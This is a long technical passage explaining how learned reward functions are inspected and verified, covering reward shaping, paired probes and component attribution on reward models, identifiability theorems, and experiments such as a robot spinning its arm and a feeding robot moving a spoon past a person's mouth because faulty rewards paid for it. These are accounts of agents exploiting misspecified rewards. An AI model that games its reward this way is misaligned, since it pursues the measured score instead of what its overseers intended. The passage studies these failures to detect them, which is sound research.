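| Move | Shaped reward | Added term | Simplified reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to A | 3 | 0.5 × (−2) − 1 = −2 | 1 |
| A to end | −2 | 0 − (−2) = 2 | 0 |
| S to B | 1 | 0.5 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
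| B to end | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

The inspector now sees only a reward of 1 for going to A, which is all the agent's choice depends on. Jenner and Gleave deliberately obscured a simple gridworld reward with shaping and recovered similarly clear pictures.

Simplifying a learned reward also makes a messy plot more informative, because if the noise remains, harmless shaping probably isn't the cause. Jenner and Gleave reached this conclusion about rewards learned for mountain car, a standard control task in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. They thought the remaining noise probably reflected real errors in the rewards.

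### Generated trajectories

Inventing inputs by hand is slow, and a single state reveals little about behaviour over several steps. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert automated the process in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024). Their method takes part of a recorded trajectory, generates an alternative that starts from the same state but continues differently, and shows the user both with their average rewards. In their example, a car that drives straight ahead receives +4 and one that swerves receives +2, so the user may suspect that the reward function penalizes swerving.

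Most alternatives would be uninformative, so the method scores each one on six criteria and takes a weighted sum. The two trajectories should have very different rewards, be otherwise similar, and be short. The alternative should be something a policy trained on the reward might plausibly do. It should branch off at a state where the policy strongly favours some actions over others, and it should differ from the examples the user has already seen.

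One of the two algorithms for finding such alternatives is a tree search. From each state in the original trajectory, it tries sequences of actions, finishes each one with random moves, scores the resulting pair, and uses the scores to decide which branches to explore further. The other algorithm is simpler. It makes three moves that depart from the original and then follows the policy. The tree search took about 15 seconds per explanation, and the simpler algorithm took about 5.

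Both algorithms use a policy already trained on the reward, so this technique loses much of the advantage of checking a reward before training. Wehner and colleagues already had such a policy because they learned their reward with AIRL, which trains a policy at the same time. They also needed an environment they could reset to earlier states, which is easy in a simulator and usually impossible on a road.

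It is also unclear how much people would learn from the explanations, because the only test used a neural network in place of a human. Wehner and colleagues trained this network on 800 explanations of one reward, learned for a gridworld in which an agent rescues people from a burning building. The network then predicted the rewards of new trajectories. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the real ones, so they accounted for at most 36% of the variation.

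### Paired probes

A swerving car also gets closer to the next lane, so one comparison cannot show whether the swerving or the closeness lowered its reward. An inspector has more control with text. In a *paired probe*, they write two responses to the same prompt that differ in one feature, such as length, confidence or flattery. They score both with the reward model, subtract one score from the other, and repeat this for many prompts. A Bradley–Terry reward can add the same arbitrary amount to the score of every response to a prompt, but the subtraction cancels it out because both responses share a prompt.

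Nadaf's library reports the result as Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by a measure of how much the results vary. A positive value means the feature raises the score. The library comes with only one to three pairs per feature, and its single pair for repetition gave an infinite effect size because one pair has no variation to divide by. Nadaf recommends that users supply their own, larger sets.

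Changing only one feature of an answer is hard. A longer answer usually contains more information, and a reader might reasonably prefer it for that. A test of whether a reward model gives higher scores for length itself should use a longer answer that adds only padding.

### Splitting a language model's score into parts

Most language-model rewards allow an inspector to go further and divide the score exactly among the network's components. The model processes a response by passing a list of numbers, or vector, through a series of layers. Each layer has two components. The *attention* component brings in information from other tokens, and the *MLP*, a small network of its own, processes each token separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. If the vector starts as $e$, and layer $\ell$ adds $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$, then the vector at the end is

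$$h = e + \sum_\ell (a_\ell + m_\ell).$$

The last step, the *reward head*, multiplies this vector by a fixed vector of weights $w$ and adds a constant $b$:

$$r = w \cdot h + b.$$

Substituting the sum for $h$ gives

$$r = w \cdot e + \sum_\ell (w \cdot a_\ell + w \cdot m_\ell) + b.$$

Every component now has a share of the score, and the shares add up to the total. (Nadaf counts the model's final normalization step as part of $w$.) Calculating the shares is called *component attribution*.

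A component can affect the reward even if its share is zero, so its share is not a reliable measure of its importance. Suppose $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0$, and the vector starts as (1, 0). An early attention component adds (0, 4). A later MLP copies the second number into the first position, adding (4, 0). The final vector is (5, 4) and the reward is 5. The attention component's share is $w \cdot (0, 4) = 0$, and the MLP's share is 4. But without the attention component, the MLP would have nothing to copy and the reward would drop to 1.

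*Activation patching* measures a single component's causal effect on the score. The inspector runs the model on a preferred and a rejected response, then runs it on the preferred response again with that component's output replaced by its output from the rejected one. The later layers recalculate, and the resulting change in the score is the component's effect.

In April 2026, Nadaf compared the two measures on Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, two open reward models with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers each. Attribution results were very consistent across about 695 preference pairs per model from RewardBench. In both models, the final MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of every 200 pairs in the helpfulness, safety and correctness categories. Taken alone, these results would suggest that the score comes mainly from the end of the network.

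Patching gave different results. Nadaf ranked the 64 components by the size of their share and again by the size of their causal effect, as measured by patching. The rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged −0.256 for Skywork-Reward and −0.027 for ArmoRM. In Skywork-Reward's helpfulness example, the final MLP had the largest share, 5.60, but almost no causal effect. The first MLP had the largest effect, 30.31, and an unremarkable share. Nadaf's explanation is that other paths through the network compensate for the loss of a late component, while nothing downstream can make up for the loss of an early one.

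These correlations come from far fewer examples than the attribution results. Patching all the components takes about 30 minutes per pair, compared with 10 seconds for attribution, and Nadaf patched only the first pair in each of the three categories. The individual correlations ranged from −0.445 to +0.125. This is too little evidence to conclude that components with large shares generally have small effects, but enough to make assuming they have large effects unsafe.

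Two other details weaken the comparison. ArmoRM has no single $w$ because it scores 19 objectives and combines them differently for each prompt, so Nadaf used the average of 19 vectors. Patching the first layer may also be close to changing the words of the response. If so, a large effect there would be little evidence of how the model judges those words.

Anyone inspecting the internals of a reward model should treat attribution as a source of hypotheses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, similarly describes saliency maps and other observational tools as clues that need causal tests. Even if the final MLP adds most of the score for flattering answers, changing it might not stop the model from rewarding flattery. To find out, the inspector has to make the change and run the model again.

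Even a reliable causal map would show where a score comes from, but not whether it is right. Inspectors looking for faults will usually do better to start with paired probes, because they know whether flattery should raise the score but not what the final MLP should contribute to it.

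## How much of a reward can be read off a policy

An optimal policy goes to the state its reward ranks first, so its rollouts reveal very little about the rest of the ranking. In the three-state example from the first section, watching the agent go to A does not reveal that its reward ranks C above B. Two of the six possible rankings put A first, and the agent would go to A under either. With ten states, 362,880 rankings put A first. Blocking A would reveal which state comes second, blocking that one as well would reveal the third, and so on. A checker who wanted the whole ranking of ten states would need nine environments, counting the original.

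A much smaller change can also expose a difference. Gleave and colleagues designed two rewards, Path and Cliff, for a three-by-three grid. If the agent always moves as intended, both rewards have the same optimal policy, in which the agent walks along the middle row. The optimal policies can differ if the floor is slippery. Under Cliff, the agent loses 4 if it slips over the edge but only 1 if it walks along the top row. Ignoring discounting and whatever follows a fall, it therefore takes the top row once the total chance of falling from the middle row exceeds one in four. A checker who watched both agents on a dry floor could wrongly conclude that the rewards were equivalent, but their EPIC distance is 0.27.

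Two other rewards for the same grid, Sparse and Dense, look very different when plotted, but the distance between them is 0 because they differ only by shaping and rescaling.

### Changes that leave no trace

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much each kind of evidence reveals about a reward. For each kind, they assume unlimited evidence from one fixed environment and ask which changes to the reward would leave that evidence the same. No check that relies only on that evidence can detect those changes.

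For optimal policies, the undetectable changes go far beyond potential shaping. Give every state $s$ any new value $\Psi(s)$, and then choose any reward $R$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,S') + \gamma\Psi(S')\right] \le \Psi(s),$$

with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before. The average is over the next state $S'$, which may depend on chance. The old optimal actions stay optimal, and every other action only has to be worse, by any margin at all. In the three-state example, rewards of 10, 5 and 1 for A, B and C have the same optimal policy as 10, 1 and 5, or 10, −1,000 and 9.99. Skalse and colleagues prove that these are the only changes that preserve the set of optimal policies.

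Some of these changes involve chance events. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. The agent's choice depends on the average reward, so a reward of 4 for either state leads to the same behaviour as 10 for X and −2 for Y.

An agent that sometimes takes worse actions reveals more. A *softly optimal* policy gives every action some probability, but favours the better ones:

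$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ and acting optimally from then on, and the *temperature* $\beta$ sets how random the choice is. With $\beta = 1$ and rewards of 3, 2 and 1, the agent goes to A 67% of the time, to B 24% and to C 9%. If the learned reward swaps B and C, the last two percentages also swap, so the checker can see the mistake without blocking A. Skalse and colleagues show that a softly optimal policy determines the reward except for potential shaping and how reward is divided between chance outcomes. The same holds for a common variant that accounts for randomness in the agent's later choices too.

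Comparisons between trajectories reveal more still, especially if the person making them is a little unreliable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person who prefers one clip to another 73% of the time sees a reward gap of 1 between them, so the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of each gap, whereas comparisons made without mistakes reveal only the order. Suppose three prizes are worth 0, 1 and 3, and a learned reward gives them 0, 2 and 3. The order is right, so no noiseless comparison of single prizes can expose the error. If an agent can have either the middle prize or a coin flip between the other two, it should choose the coin flip, which is worth 1.5 on average, over the middle prize, which is worth 1. An agent trained on the learned reward takes the middle prize instead, because the learned reward values it at 2 and the coin flip at 1.5.

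The table shows which changes each kind of evidence can reveal. "Visible" means at least some changes of that type would alter the evidence.

| Evidence | Potential shaping | Multiplying by a positive number | Moving reward between chance outcomes | Re-ranking inferior options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All optimal policies | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| A softly optimal policy, temperature known | Hidden | Visible | Hidden | Visible |
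| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Hidden if every starting state has the same potential | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips of any length | Visible | Hidden | Visible | Visible |

If clips can differ in length, noisy comparisons also determine the reward's zero point, because a person can in theory compare a one-step clip with an empty one, whose total reward is zero. Comparisons of equally long clips cannot determine it. Skalse and colleagues warn that the results for noisy comparisons depend on people's mistakes following exactly the assumed formula, and on having enough data to measure how often those mistakes occur.

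How a reward ranks suboptimal policies matters because real training rarely finds an optimal one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by the changes in the table's first three columns. A softly optimal policy therefore determines the whole ranking, whereas the set of optimal policies does so only if the environment has one state and two actions. But to infer the ranking from a softly optimal policy, a checker has to know the formula the agent uses to choose actions. The checker can be wrong about the temperature, but after any other mistake about the formula, the inferred ranking is no longer guaranteed to be correct.

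Rollouts contain less information than the policy itself, because they only cover the states the agent visits. For an optimal agent, the reward elsewhere can be almost anything, as long as the agent wouldn't earn more by leaving its usual path. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theory for soft policies from finite environments to continuous ones, such as those in robotics, and finds the same two gaps there: potential shaping and states the agent never visits.

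### Small changes to the environment

Moving reward between chance outcomes is harmless as long as the odds stay the same. For example, the learned reward for the earlier action that leads to X or Y might be 1,000,000 for X and −999,992 for Y. With equal odds, the average is 4, as it should be. If the chance of X rises from 50% to 50.1%, the average jumps to about 2,004, and the agent may start taking the action at every opportunity, even though the true average is still 4.

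Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. If some kind of evidence can't reveal how the reward is divided between chance outcomes, then after any change to the transition probabilities, however slight, two rewards that match all the evidence from the old environment can be as far apart in the new one as any two rewards can be. The same happens if the discount factor changes and the evidence can't reveal potential shaping. Both problems affect all three kinds of policy they study, the optimal one and the two soft ones.

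These are worst cases, since a neural network is unlikely to learn enormous rewards that happen to cancel out, and most small changes to an environment presumably do little harm. Still, the theorems mean that no number of good rollouts in one environment can guarantee good behaviour in another. Noisy comparisons of clips avoid the problem with chance outcomes because they reveal the rewards for X and Y separately, but they give no information about transitions that were impossible in the original environment.

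### Recovering the reward from a language model

Language-model developers often train in a way that makes the reward much easier to recover. They subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy departs from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The training objective for a prompt $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

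where $y$ is a response and $\beta$ now sets the strength of the penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the policy that maximizes this:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

It is another soft policy, except that it starts from the reference policy's probabilities rather than equal ones. Anyone who knows both sets of probabilities can turn the formula around, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does:

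$$R(x,y) = \beta\left(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\right).$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the checker subtracts one response's reward from another's. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives the formula for the difference. Suppose $\beta = 0.5$, and training has raised the probability of one response from 20% to 40% and lowered that of another from 20% to 10%. The first response's reward must be higher than the second's by $0.5 \times (\log 2 - \log 0.5)$, or about 0.69.

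So the policy determines the reward up to an additive constant for each prompt, which Bradley–Terry comparisons also leave undetermined. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this relationship to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. As *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains, DPO treats the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's as an implicit reward.

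In principle, a checker could run a paired probe on a reward model they have never seen. They would write two responses, calculate the probability of each under the trained model and the reference model, and apply the formula. Neither model would have to generate the responses.

But the formula holds only at the exact optimum, and real training stops before reaching it. A response that training never sampled may have kept roughly its old probability, whatever its reward. The checker also needs to know $\beta$ to recover the scale of the reward because, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, multiplying the reward by a positive number has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that number. A developer who has the reward model can get its scores more simply and reliably by running it.

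### Why samples still hide faults

Most people who judge a policy by its rollouts look at a sample of responses, not the exact probabilities, so small differences in reward are very hard to detect. Suppose there are only two responses, equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards of 0.001 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. The trained policy chooses the first response 50.025% of the time, or 49.975% if the rewards are swapped. Telling these two policies apart with 95% confidence takes about ten million samples. Confusing the two rewards hardly matters at this setting, but without the penalty the policy would choose the higher-reward response every time. Skalse and Abate prove that any continuous rule for turning rewards into policies will produce almost identical policies from some pairs of very different rewards.

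Large errors can be hard to see too, if they affect a response that the reference policy almost never gives. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* notes that a high reward raises a response's probability only relative to its probability under the reference policy. Suppose that a bad response has a reference probability $p_0$ of one in a million and the reward model gives it an undeserved bonus $b$, while all other responses have a reward of zero. At the optimum its probability is

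$$p = \frac{p_0\, e^{b/\beta}}{1 - p_0 + p_0\, e^{b/\beta}}.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, this gives:

| Undeserved bonus | How often the trained policy gives the response | Chance that 1,000 rollouts all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| 3 | about 1 in 2,500 | 67% |
| 4 | about 1 in 340 | 5% |
| 6 | about 1 in 7 | practically zero |

With a bonus of 3, training makes the bad response about 400 times more common, but a checker who reads 1,000 rollouts on that prompt will probably miss it and approve the reward. If users then send the prompt a million times, they will get the bad response about 400 times. With a bonus of 6, the checker will almost certainly see it. The same arithmetic applies to a whole class of bad responses, such as those that cite an invented law, if their combined reference probability is one in a million.

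Comparing the rewards for the bad response and an ordinary one would reveal either bonus immediately, but the checker has to think of the bad response first. Rollouts can reveal the fault even if the checker hasn't thought of that response, but only if the bonus is large enough to overcome the response's rarity.

The table assumes that training reaches the optimum, which favors the rollout method. Reinforcement learning has to sample a response before it can reinforce it. Suppose the probability of the bad response stays at one in a million until the policy first produces it. A training run that draws 100,000 responses to this prompt then has less than a 10% chance of ever producing it. Even a bonus of 6 could then go unnoticed until someone trains on the same reward for longer or starts from a different model.

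### Testing an agent in two invented worlds

Skalse and colleagues suggest that evidence from several environments could narrow down the possible rewards. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) show that two environments can be enough if the checker can choose them. They wanted a short set of questions that would establish whether any given robot acts on a person's values.

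They first show that if a tester can only observe a robot's actions, and knows nothing about how it chooses them, no finite number of observations can prove that its policy is optimal. A robot that takes the wrong action 1% of the time in some state has a 37% chance of choosing correctly 100 times in a row in that state.

They therefore assume that the robot is *rational*, meaning that it only takes actions that are optimal for some reward function. Its behaviour in one environment is then evidence about its behaviour in others.

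The test starts by rescaling the user's reward so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. From every other state, the robot can either stay there forever or gamble, going to the best state with probability $\alpha$ and to the worst with probability $1 - \alpha$. After gambling, it stays forever in the state it reaches. If the robot chooses to stay, its current state must be worth at least as much as the gamble under the robot's own reward, and if it gambles, the state must be worth no more than the gamble.

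The tester builds two environments from these choices. In the first, $\alpha$ is slightly below each state's true value, so the robot should stay everywhere. In the second, $\alpha$ is slightly above, so it should gamble everywhere. A robot that acts correctly in both must value every state to within that small margin of its true value.

In the earlier three-state example, A is worth 1 to the user, B is worth 0.6 and C is worth 0, and the margin is 0.05. In the first environment, the gamble from B leads to A with a probability of 55% and to C otherwise. It is worth 0.55 to the user, so the robot should stay at B. But if the learned reward swaps the values of B and C, the gamble is worth 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.82 under that reward and staying is worth 0. The robot therefore takes the gamble, which reveals the swap even though A is still reachable.

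The margin also limits the harm an undetected error can do. An error of at most $\delta$ per step adds up to at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ over a discounted lifetime. The learned reward could overstate the return of the robot's policy by that much and understate the return of the best policy by the same amount, so the robot's regret is at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a margin of 0.05, regret is at most 1, compared with a maximum possible return of 10. This bound holds in every environment with the same states and discount factor, whatever the actions or transition probabilities.

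The assumption of rationality is very strong. Trained policies are rarely optimal even in familiar environments, and a neural network placed in one of these invented worlds might well keep acting as it did in training. The tester could retrain it there, but then a wrong answer might come from the training algorithm. A robot with the same reward everywhere is also a problem, because every action is optimal for it and it could give all the right answers by chance. The proof does not cover this case, because it divides by the difference between the robot's best and worst rewards, which is zero here.

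The tester also has to be able to build the environments. In a gridworld, it is easy to write a rule that moves the robot from any square to the best or the worst one. Doing the same in most simulators would require rewriting the physics, and nobody can do it with a real car. Although the test has only two queries, each requires the robot's action in every state, so a game with a million states requires about two million answers.

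Brown and colleagues also developed more practical tests for a single environment, in which the robot chooses between trajectories. These tests assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In a gridworld with a goal, some land and some water, two questions were enough to verify any rational robot. In a driving simulator with a simulated user, one test with six questions classified every reward correctly. In a pilot study where real people provided the preferences, accuracy was 72%.

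Someone checking a learned reward has a simpler option than the two invented worlds. The tester must know the user's true reward in every state to set the odds of each gamble. If they also have the learned reward, they can compare the two rewards state by state without any robot, as Brown and colleagues point out.

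## Do faults found in a reward show up in behaviour? Games and control tasks

Many different rewards lead to the same behaviour, so a fault found by inspecting a reward may never affect what an agent does. To learn when it does, researchers have to both inspect the reward and train a policy on it. Michaud and colleagues did both in a gridworld and two Atari games. They trained reward networks by regression on the true reward, using an expert's rollouts, so the labels contained no human error. Some of the networks still learned unintended rules.

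### A gridworld reward that learned the wrong rule

The gridworld is an 11-by-11 greyscale picture. At the start of each episode, a goal block appears at random in the top left or the bottom right. The agent gets a reward of 1 for covering the goal and 0 otherwise. To compute the reward, the environment's code finds the goal in the picture before the move and checks whether the agent covers it in the picture after the move. A network that had learned the same rule would need both pictures.

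The gradients suggested that the learned reward was using only one. They were far larger for the "after" picture than for the "before" picture. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had found a shortcut. An agent that covers the goal also hides it, so "no goal visible" predicts the reward just as well as "goal reached". They tested this with invented pictures:

| Picture after the move | Correct reward | Learned reward |
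|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent on one | 1 | About 0 |
| Many goals, with the agent on one | 1 | Well below 0 |

Policies trained on this reward earned almost the same return as policies trained on the true reward, even though an inspector would have good reason to reject it. Michaud and colleagues then put goals in both corners at once, which changed the learned reward's values completely. It was now about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative the rest of the time, but the returns were still almost identical.

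The table suggests why. The learned reward seems to fall as the number of visible goals rises. When the agent reaches one of the two goals on the screen, it covers that goal and leaves only one visible, so the reward still goes up. If it goes from −0.1 to 0, adding 0.1 to every reward and multiplying by 10 gives 0 and 1, which are the true rewards. If all episodes have the same length, neither change affects which policy is best. The learned reward followed the wrong rule, but for the moves an agent could make in this gridworld, it was roughly the true reward with a different scale and zero point.

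Michaud and colleagues describe an environment in which the same fault would be catastrophic. It contains an object that removes every goal when the agent touches it. With one goal, covering the goal and destroying it both bring a learned reward of about 1, so the agent would probably head for the goal or the object, whichever was closer. With two goals, covering one brings a learned reward of about 0 and destroying both brings about 1, so the agent should prefer the object, which would give it a true return of 0.

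Nobody ran this experiment, but the prediction follows fairly directly from the picture with no goal in it, as long as the network doesn't react to the goal-destroying object itself. An inspector needed only that picture to find the fault, while someone relying on rollouts would have had to think of adding such an object.

### Breakout and Seaquest

The Atari rewards had to predict from the screen whether the player had just scored. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out blocks, the occlusion maps showed that the network relied mostly on the ball. That makes sense, because a ball close to the blocks and moving towards them is about to score. In Seaquest, the network relied mostly on the score display.

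Seaquest and Breakout both display the score. Seaquest updates it in the same step as the reward, so a network can detect the reward by noticing that some digits have changed, even if it can't read them. Breakout updates it one step later, which is too late to help the network detect that reward.

When Michaud and colleagues erased the score from the screen, the learned Breakout reward still gave the right values at the right times, while the learned Seaquest reward became much noisier. An inspector would therefore trust the Breakout reward more. The researchers then trained policies for 10 million steps on the true and learned rewards, with and without the score on the screen. The last column below shows the return from training on the learned reward divided by the return from training on the true one.

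| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

These results don't match the inspection. The reward that looked sound trained policies that earned well under half as much as the control. The reward that depended on the score display trained policies that earned slightly more, and more still once the display was removed.

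The jump from 41% to 58% is misleading, though. Hiding the score lowered the return of policies trained on the learned Seaquest reward by 24%, and the ratio rose only because the return of policies trained on the true reward fell by 47%. It isn't obvious why hiding the score hurt the second group so much, since a player doesn't need to see the score to play well. The table has one figure for each condition and no error bars, so much of the difference could be chance variation between training runs.

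The Seaquest result shows that a reward can lose the feature it relies on most and still train a policy that Michaud and colleagues describe as better than random. It doesn't show that the fault was harmless, because 540 is far below 934.

The Breakout result is harder to interpret because the table is consistent with two explanations. The reward may have had errors that the heat maps of ordinary play didn't reveal, since the network learned from an expert's games and a policy that is just starting to learn produces different screens. Or the reward may have been good enough, but the algorithm may have needed more than 10 million steps to find a good policy for it.

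### Ruling out failed training

Calculating both policies' returns under the learned reward would also have helped. If the policy trained on the true reward gets the higher return, training has failed, because the algorithm didn't find a policy that the learned reward ranks above the one it produced. If the badly behaved policy gets the higher return, the learned reward is at fault, because it ranks bad behaviour above good.

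*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison for three simulated robots. One had to reach a target with its arm, one to feed a person with a spoon, and one to scratch an itch on a person's arm. Each reward network learned from 52,326 preference comparisons that a program had made using the true reward.

| Task and accuracy on new comparisons | Policy trained on | Return on learned reward | Return on true reward | Success rate |
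|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching (96.6%) | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding (97.6%) | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Scratching (92.8%) | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy it trained above the good one, so more training would not have helped. Accuracy on new comparisons did not reveal this problem. In another experiment, where the comparisons contained errors, some rewards with 99.5% accuracy trained worse policies than rewards with 98.5% accuracy.

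Gradients did help explain what went wrong. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun it as fast as it could. Speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and the learned reward had a correspondingly small positive gradient for speed. An inspector might well have ignored a gradient that small. But a spinning arm can move far faster than anything in the training data, and at those speeds the small gradient added more reward than reaching the target did. When Tien and colleagues removed speed and the other irrelevant features from the network's input, the policy improved drastically, which is good evidence that these features caused the bad behaviour.

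In most of the feeding robot's training data, the spoon approached the person's mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller *signed* difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, instead of a smaller distance. This difference is positive in front of the mouth, zero at the mouth and negative behind it, so the learned reward kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. Removing irrelevant features didn't fix this, because the position of the spoon is relevant.

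The gridworld reward had a similar fault to these two. Each network had learned a rule that agreed with the true reward on its training data and disagreed elsewhere. The robots could easily reach situations where the rule was wrong, by spinning the arm or moving the spoon past the mouth, and doing so increased their learned reward. But the gridworld agent could remove a goal only by covering it. The best predictor of whether a fault will show up in behaviour seems to be whether the agent can reach a situation where exploiting the fault increases its learned reward.

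### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Heat maps can't answer that question, partly because they also highlight changes in reward that have no effect on the best policy. Michaud and colleagues suggested EPIC as a starting point for something better. The name stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, and Gleave and colleagues designed it to ignore potential shaping and scale. It has three steps:

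1. Choose a *coverage distribution*, which is a set of transitions with a weight for each.
2. Remove the shaping from both rewards.
3. Calculate the correlation between the results over the coverage distribution, and convert it into a distance.

For the second step, let $m(s)$ be the average reward for leaving state $s$, over actions and next states drawn at random and independently of each other. Let $\bar m$ be the average of $m(s)$ over randomly drawn states. The step replaces each reward with

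$$R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\, m(s') - \gamma\, \bar m.$$

If shaping raises the potential of $s$ by 1, every reward for leaving $s$ and their mean $m(s)$ both fall by 1, so subtracting $m(s)$ cancels the change. The term $\gamma\, m(s')$ cancels a change in the next state's potential, and the last term cancels any constant.

For example, suppose there are two equally likely states, X and Y, and $\gamma = 0.5$. The reward is 4 for moving from X to Y and 0 for every other transition. A second reward adds shaping to the first, with potentials of 8 for X and 4 for Y.

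| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either one after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | −4 | −1.5 |
| X to Y | 4 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Y to X | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Y to Y | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |

The shaped reward looks as if it discourages the only move that should pay, but step 2 turns both rewards into the same numbers. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two rewards after this step, the distance between them is

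$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. Here it is 0. A reward that gave 4 for *staying* at X would become 2.5, −2.5, 0.5 and −0.5 after step 2. With equal weights on the four moves, its correlation with the original is −0.87 and its distance is 0.97.

### What the distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small enough distance from the true reward $R$ guarantees low regret. If an agent follows the best policy for the learned reward, then

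$$\text{Regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\, D,$$

where $\|R\|_2$ measures the overall size of the true reward and $K$ depends on the coverage distribution. To find $K$, consider every transition that the best policy for either reward might make, at any time step. The probability of that transition at that step must be no more than $K$ times its weight in the coverage distribution. If a policy makes some transition 10% of the time and the coverage distribution gives it a weight of 1%, then $K$ has to be at least 10. If the weight is zero, no value of $K$ is large enough and the theorem guarantees nothing.

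This condition applies to the best policy for the true reward and also to the best policy for the *learned* one, and the checker won't know where that second policy goes without training it. In a small environment, the checker can give every transition the same weight, but then $K$ can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

The resulting bound is very loose. In a three-by-three grid with five actions, $K$ could be 405. With $\gamma = 0.99$, and even if $\|R\|_2$ is only 1, the theorem allows a regret of up to 648,000 times the distance. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, no policy can have a regret above 200, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.0003. The theorem is still useful because it shows that regret must vanish as the distance goes to zero, including in untested environments, provided the coverage condition holds there.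 Experiments are needed to show whether a distance of 0.03 or 0.3 predicts anything.

### Distances and returns in PointMaze

Gleave and colleagues tested the distance in PointMaze, the maze where an agent must get around a wall. They compared five rewards with the true one, then trained policies on all of them, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The coverage distributions came from a policy that moved at random, an expert policy, and a mixture that occasionally switched between the two.

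| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
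| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, the distances predicted the returns well under any of the three distributions. The two rewards with distances of 0.1 or below trained good policies in both mazes, and the two at 0.4 or above trained bad ones. The distance also closely tracked regret while the rewards were still being learned. It is a less reliable measure of how bad a reward is. With the mixture, one AIRL reward had more than twice the distance of the other, but their returns in the original maze differed by only about three points.

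The policies trained on comparisons did better in the altered maze than those trained on the true reward, which could happen only if training on the true reward did not find the best policy. The control in these experiments is therefore imperfect, which is another reason to interpret the Atari ratios cautiously.

Mirage, a deliberately flawed reward, is too high near one spot far from the goal. With random coverage, its distance from the true reward was 0.017, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.9994. With expert coverage, its distance was exactly the same as the approximation gave when comparing the true reward with itself. Mixing expert and random actions revealed the fault because the expert actions often took the agent around the wall, and the random ones then took it off the expert's path and towards the spot.

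Some coverage distributions produced both kinds of error at once. When Gleave and colleagues confined a random policy to a tiny square that excluded the goal, the regression reward's distance from the true reward was 0.705, and Mirage's was 0.00003. A checker using those transitions would have rejected the regression reward, which trained good policies, and approved Mirage, which trained terrible ones.

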